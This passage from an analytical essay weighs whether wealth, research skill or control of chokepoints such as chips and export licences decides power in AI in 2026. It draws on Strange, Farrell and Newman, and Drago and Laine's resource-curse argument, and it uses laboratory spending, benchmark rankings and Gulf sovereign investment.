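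Drago and Laine also supply an argument for this side in *The Intelligence Curse*, where they predict that the laboratories will become "the new rentiers". A rentier lives on income from something it owns, and the laboratories would collect a fee from every company and government that replaced workers with their AI. They think this could give a laboratory economic power that only states have had until now. Capital would matter more than ever, but the newest companies would own the most valuable part of it.

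### The case for chokepoints

*States and Markets* (Strange, 1988) distinguishes relational power, the ability to make another party do something, from structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which everyone else has to operate. Structural power comes from control over security, production, credit or knowledge. Its holder changes the choices open to others without pressing them on any one decision.

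Susan Strange's own example is oil. In the 1950s and 1960s the oil states owned the oil, but Western companies knew how to find and sell it. Few governments could afford to refuse the companies, because the royalties were so large compared with their other income. The states could partly challenge the companies only after they had learned the business and built up their finances from those royalties. Abu Dhabi is at a similar early stage in AI, with a site, electricity and money, while American companies have the models. The example of oil suggests that a state can gain power by taking the time to learn the business, although AI methods change much faster than oil engineering did.

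*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state comes to hold such power without planning it. Businesses tend to deal through a few hubs, because a hub is cheaper to use and becomes more valuable as others join. SWIFT, which banks use to send payment messages, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

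A state with authority over a network's hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that authority. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that the United States, with its allies' help, could both monitor other countries through the financial system and cut them off from it. On the internet, they thought, it could monitor other countries but had no domestic institutions for cutting them off.

In June 2026 an American official's letter, based on export law, stopped Anthropic from selling Claude Fable 5 to customers who had the money to pay for it. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers rented models. On 16 June Artificial Analysis ranked the model four points above every other and noted that it was "currently unavailable".

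Farrell and Newman exclude commodities with many suppliers from their theory because those markets have no hub. Open-weight models come close to being such a commodity, but buyers still need chips to run them, and very few companies make advanced chips.

### Spending and rank

If wealth determined AI capability, the biggest spenders should lead. The table compares companies' spending with their AI capability. For the four largest spenders, it uses the companies' forecasts of capital spending, collected at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). SpaceX's plan comes from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

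Anthropic's figure is a different kind of number from the others. It is based on a June report by Semafor that the company was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, or $15 billion a year. The September ranks come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The last column uses later versions of the same index, except for Amazon, whose lag is Raschka's count. Tom's Hardware places Google and Meta between 47 and 65 without giving exact scores. The Meta model is presumably Muse Wonder Full, since the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44. OpenAI's 62 comes from thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

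| Company or state | Founded | Spending in 2026 | Rank on 4 September 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1994 | $220 billion | Outside the top seven | 177 days behind (3 December) |
| Google | 1998 | $195–205 billion | 7th | Between 47 and 65 (November) |
| Microsoft | 1975 | $170 billion | Outside the top seven | No comparable score |
| Meta | 2004 | $135–145 billion | 3rd | Between 47 and 65 (November) |
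| SpaceX | 2002 (xAI 2023) | $88.1 billion | 4th | No comparable score |
| Anthropic | 2021 | At least $15 billion, on compute | Joint 1st | 65 (November) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Not public | Joint 1st | 62 (November) |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Not public | 5th | 47 (November) |
| Abu Dhabi | MGX 2024, MBZUAI 2019 | About $10 billion a year planned by MGX | Outside the top seven | 31 for K2 Horizon |

Among the five of these companies with public capital budgets, the rank correlation between spending and September standing is about −0.7, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Five companies are too few to prove that spending hurts, but these figures don't support the idea that companies that spend more rank higher. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns against mistaking resources for useful capabilities when Americans judge China's AI. Amazon is a good example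 of the difference between resources and capabilities.

The comparison is unfair to the big spenders because some of their money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. More importantly, Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, so some of their spending contributes to Anthropic's rank. The older companies' money does help produce the best models, but other companies often build them.

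The order also changes quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 23 October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had drawn level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and only Claude Opus 5.5 was higher, at 58. The autumn's models are even closer together on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates models on their work on office tasks. Opus 5.5 has 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 26. Meta, with a budget of up to $145 billion, therefore tied on this test with two companies that did not exist six years ago.

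### Starting with little

The early history of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek suggests that skill mattered more than money. OpenAI began in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion but received roughly $135 million in donations. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in 2021. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips. All three had rich backers, but hundreds of other investors could have matched these sums. The laboratories also had good researchers from the start, whom most of those investors could not have supplied.

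A late entrant would need more money. Anthropic's first $124 million corresponds to about $10 billion in 2026 if the cost of entry has risen 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier's group found for training costs. MGX plans to invest about that much in a year across all its investments. The $10 billion estimate may be too high, because Kaplan's disclosure suggests that training has become cheaper than this trend implies. Still, every laboratory in the September top seven was founded in 2023 or earlier. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, released an open model in November 2026 that scored 20, though the model is small.

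DeepSeek also shows that early success may not last. Its R1 model impressed the world in January 2025, but according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), nobody used it for economically valuable work. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored DeepSeek's best model at 36 and the leaders at 53. A shortage of good chips probably explains part of the decline, since the company tried and failed to train on Huawei's.

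### Turning money away

Anthropic refused Saudi money when FTX's large stake in the company was sold in 2024, which is the best evidence that a laboratory can reject a rich buyer. But Phenomenal World reports that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, took over the stake, and a year later Anthropic was seeking Gulf investment itself.

Anthropic could be selective about investors in 2024 because Amazon and Google were already funding its growth. A laboratory can refuse one rich investor while another is waiting, but no leading laboratory has managed without outside capital. OpenAI has not been in a position to refuse Gulf money, and Sam Altman has reportedly been pressing the region's sovereign wealth funds for $50 billion or more since early 2026.

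The Gulf funds could not demand much by threatening to leave, because other investors wanted the same shares. In 2024 and 2025 the two sides needed each other, but neither depended on any single partner.

### Laboratories with their own fortunes

By August 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is over six times what MGX plans to invest annually, so the old distinction between a rich buyer and a clever seller no longer describes MGX and Anthropic very well.

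Strange's account of credit helps explain how a small company got there. She held that "what is invested in an advanced economy is not money but credit", which people can create without saving first. Whoever wins the confidence of lenders and investors can therefore spend on a huge scale. Anthropic won that confidence with its models, and has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, equal to about twelve years of sales at August's rate. One investor told Semafor that the company was doing "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

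The largest technology companies have begun to rely more on outside money, as start-ups do. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of cash left after investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with the backing of chipmakers.

Anthropic's fortune depends on staying ahead. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 came within three points of Fable 5 and cost $0.94 per test task, against $2.75. If cheaper models remain that close, laboratories will struggle to charge a premium, and more of the profit will go to the owners of chips and data centres. The old rich would then gain from AI without leading it. They already share in the laboratories' success, as MGX's $20 billion paper gain showed. The same people could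 come to own both the laboratories' shares and the chips and data centres, reuniting the kinds of fortune that were separate in Dahl's New Haven.

### What AI income could do inside a state

Drago and Laine are mainly concerned with what happens to citizens. A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. A rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or minerals, has less reason to do so, and economists call the poor results the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect once it can replace most workers, because governments would then collect most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI.

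They suggest that the curse is taking hold if income from AI companies climbs towards the share of government revenue that oil supplies in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 among the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

The Gulf monarchies already live on income that does not depend on their citizens' work. Shares in American AI laboratories would give them another such source, this one abroad. Drago and Laine point out that Saudi Arabia's plan to reduce its dependence on oil gave it a reason to develop its people's skills. Since AI does not run out as oil does, they expect that reason to weaken.

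Drago and Laine's evidence shows that resource income alone does not determine how a country's people fare. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, at slightly above $8,000 a year. Oman cut its child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, trace most Gulf welfare states to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would continue to protect citizens, because AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts easier to stop.

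One reader of the LessWrong edition of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that countries such as Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions, and that the scenario requires AI to become good enough for every job and then stop before it becomes dangerous. The second objection is more serious, because Drago and Laine describe a stable arrangement in which a few powerful owners control AI, and the pace of AI progress in 2026 gives little reason to expect stability. But a government could start to neglect its people well before AI could do every job.

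### Different buyers and dates

Accounts of power disagree partly because they describe different buyers at different times. Wealth explains most about rich American companies since 2025, because Meta and SpaceX could buy chips without an export licence and hire people who didn't have to relocate. Skill explains most about the years up to 2023, when a good team could start with modest sums. Chokepoints explain most about foreign buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which are both rich but get different access to chips from Washington.

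Other disagreements are factual. If AI systems can make up for a shortage of human researchers, the ranking of laboratories should move closer to their ranking by spending, and Amazon should close its 177-day gap. If the leaders' private models keep compounding their advantage, that gap should grow however much Amazon spends.

It is also unclear whether a laboratory or its government gives way when they disagree. Anthropic held out against the Pentagon in February 2026 but obeyed the government's order in June to cut off foreigners' access. The government was much better at blocking sales than at obtaining what the laboratory did not want to sell.

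Whether money can get a country past a chokepoint seems to depend on the country. The UAE's investment pledge helped it get chip licences, but China's chip fund cannot buy an EUV machine.

Chokepoints may also lose their force. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter, 2025), Henry Farrell wrote that American policy had assumed that human-level AI was close and that control of chips would secure a lasting lead. He thought both assumptions were failing. AI's progress since then has made the first much more plausible, but his doubt about the second is better supported. Farrell and Newman's *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that other powers now have chokepoints of their own. China dominates the supply of rare earths, and in 2025 Washington softened its threats to keep supplies coming.

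US restrictions on access to chips still hurt Chinese AI developers. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, partly because their developers now find it harder to rent chips. The same restrictions have left data centres elsewhere in Asia with more computing capacity than they can sell.

Pressure on a buyer can also achieve less than it appears to. G42 gave up its shares in the Chinese company ByteDance to satisfy Washington, and it got its chips. But according to Phenomenal World, the shares went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm under Sheikh Tahnoon, so the emirate kept its stake.
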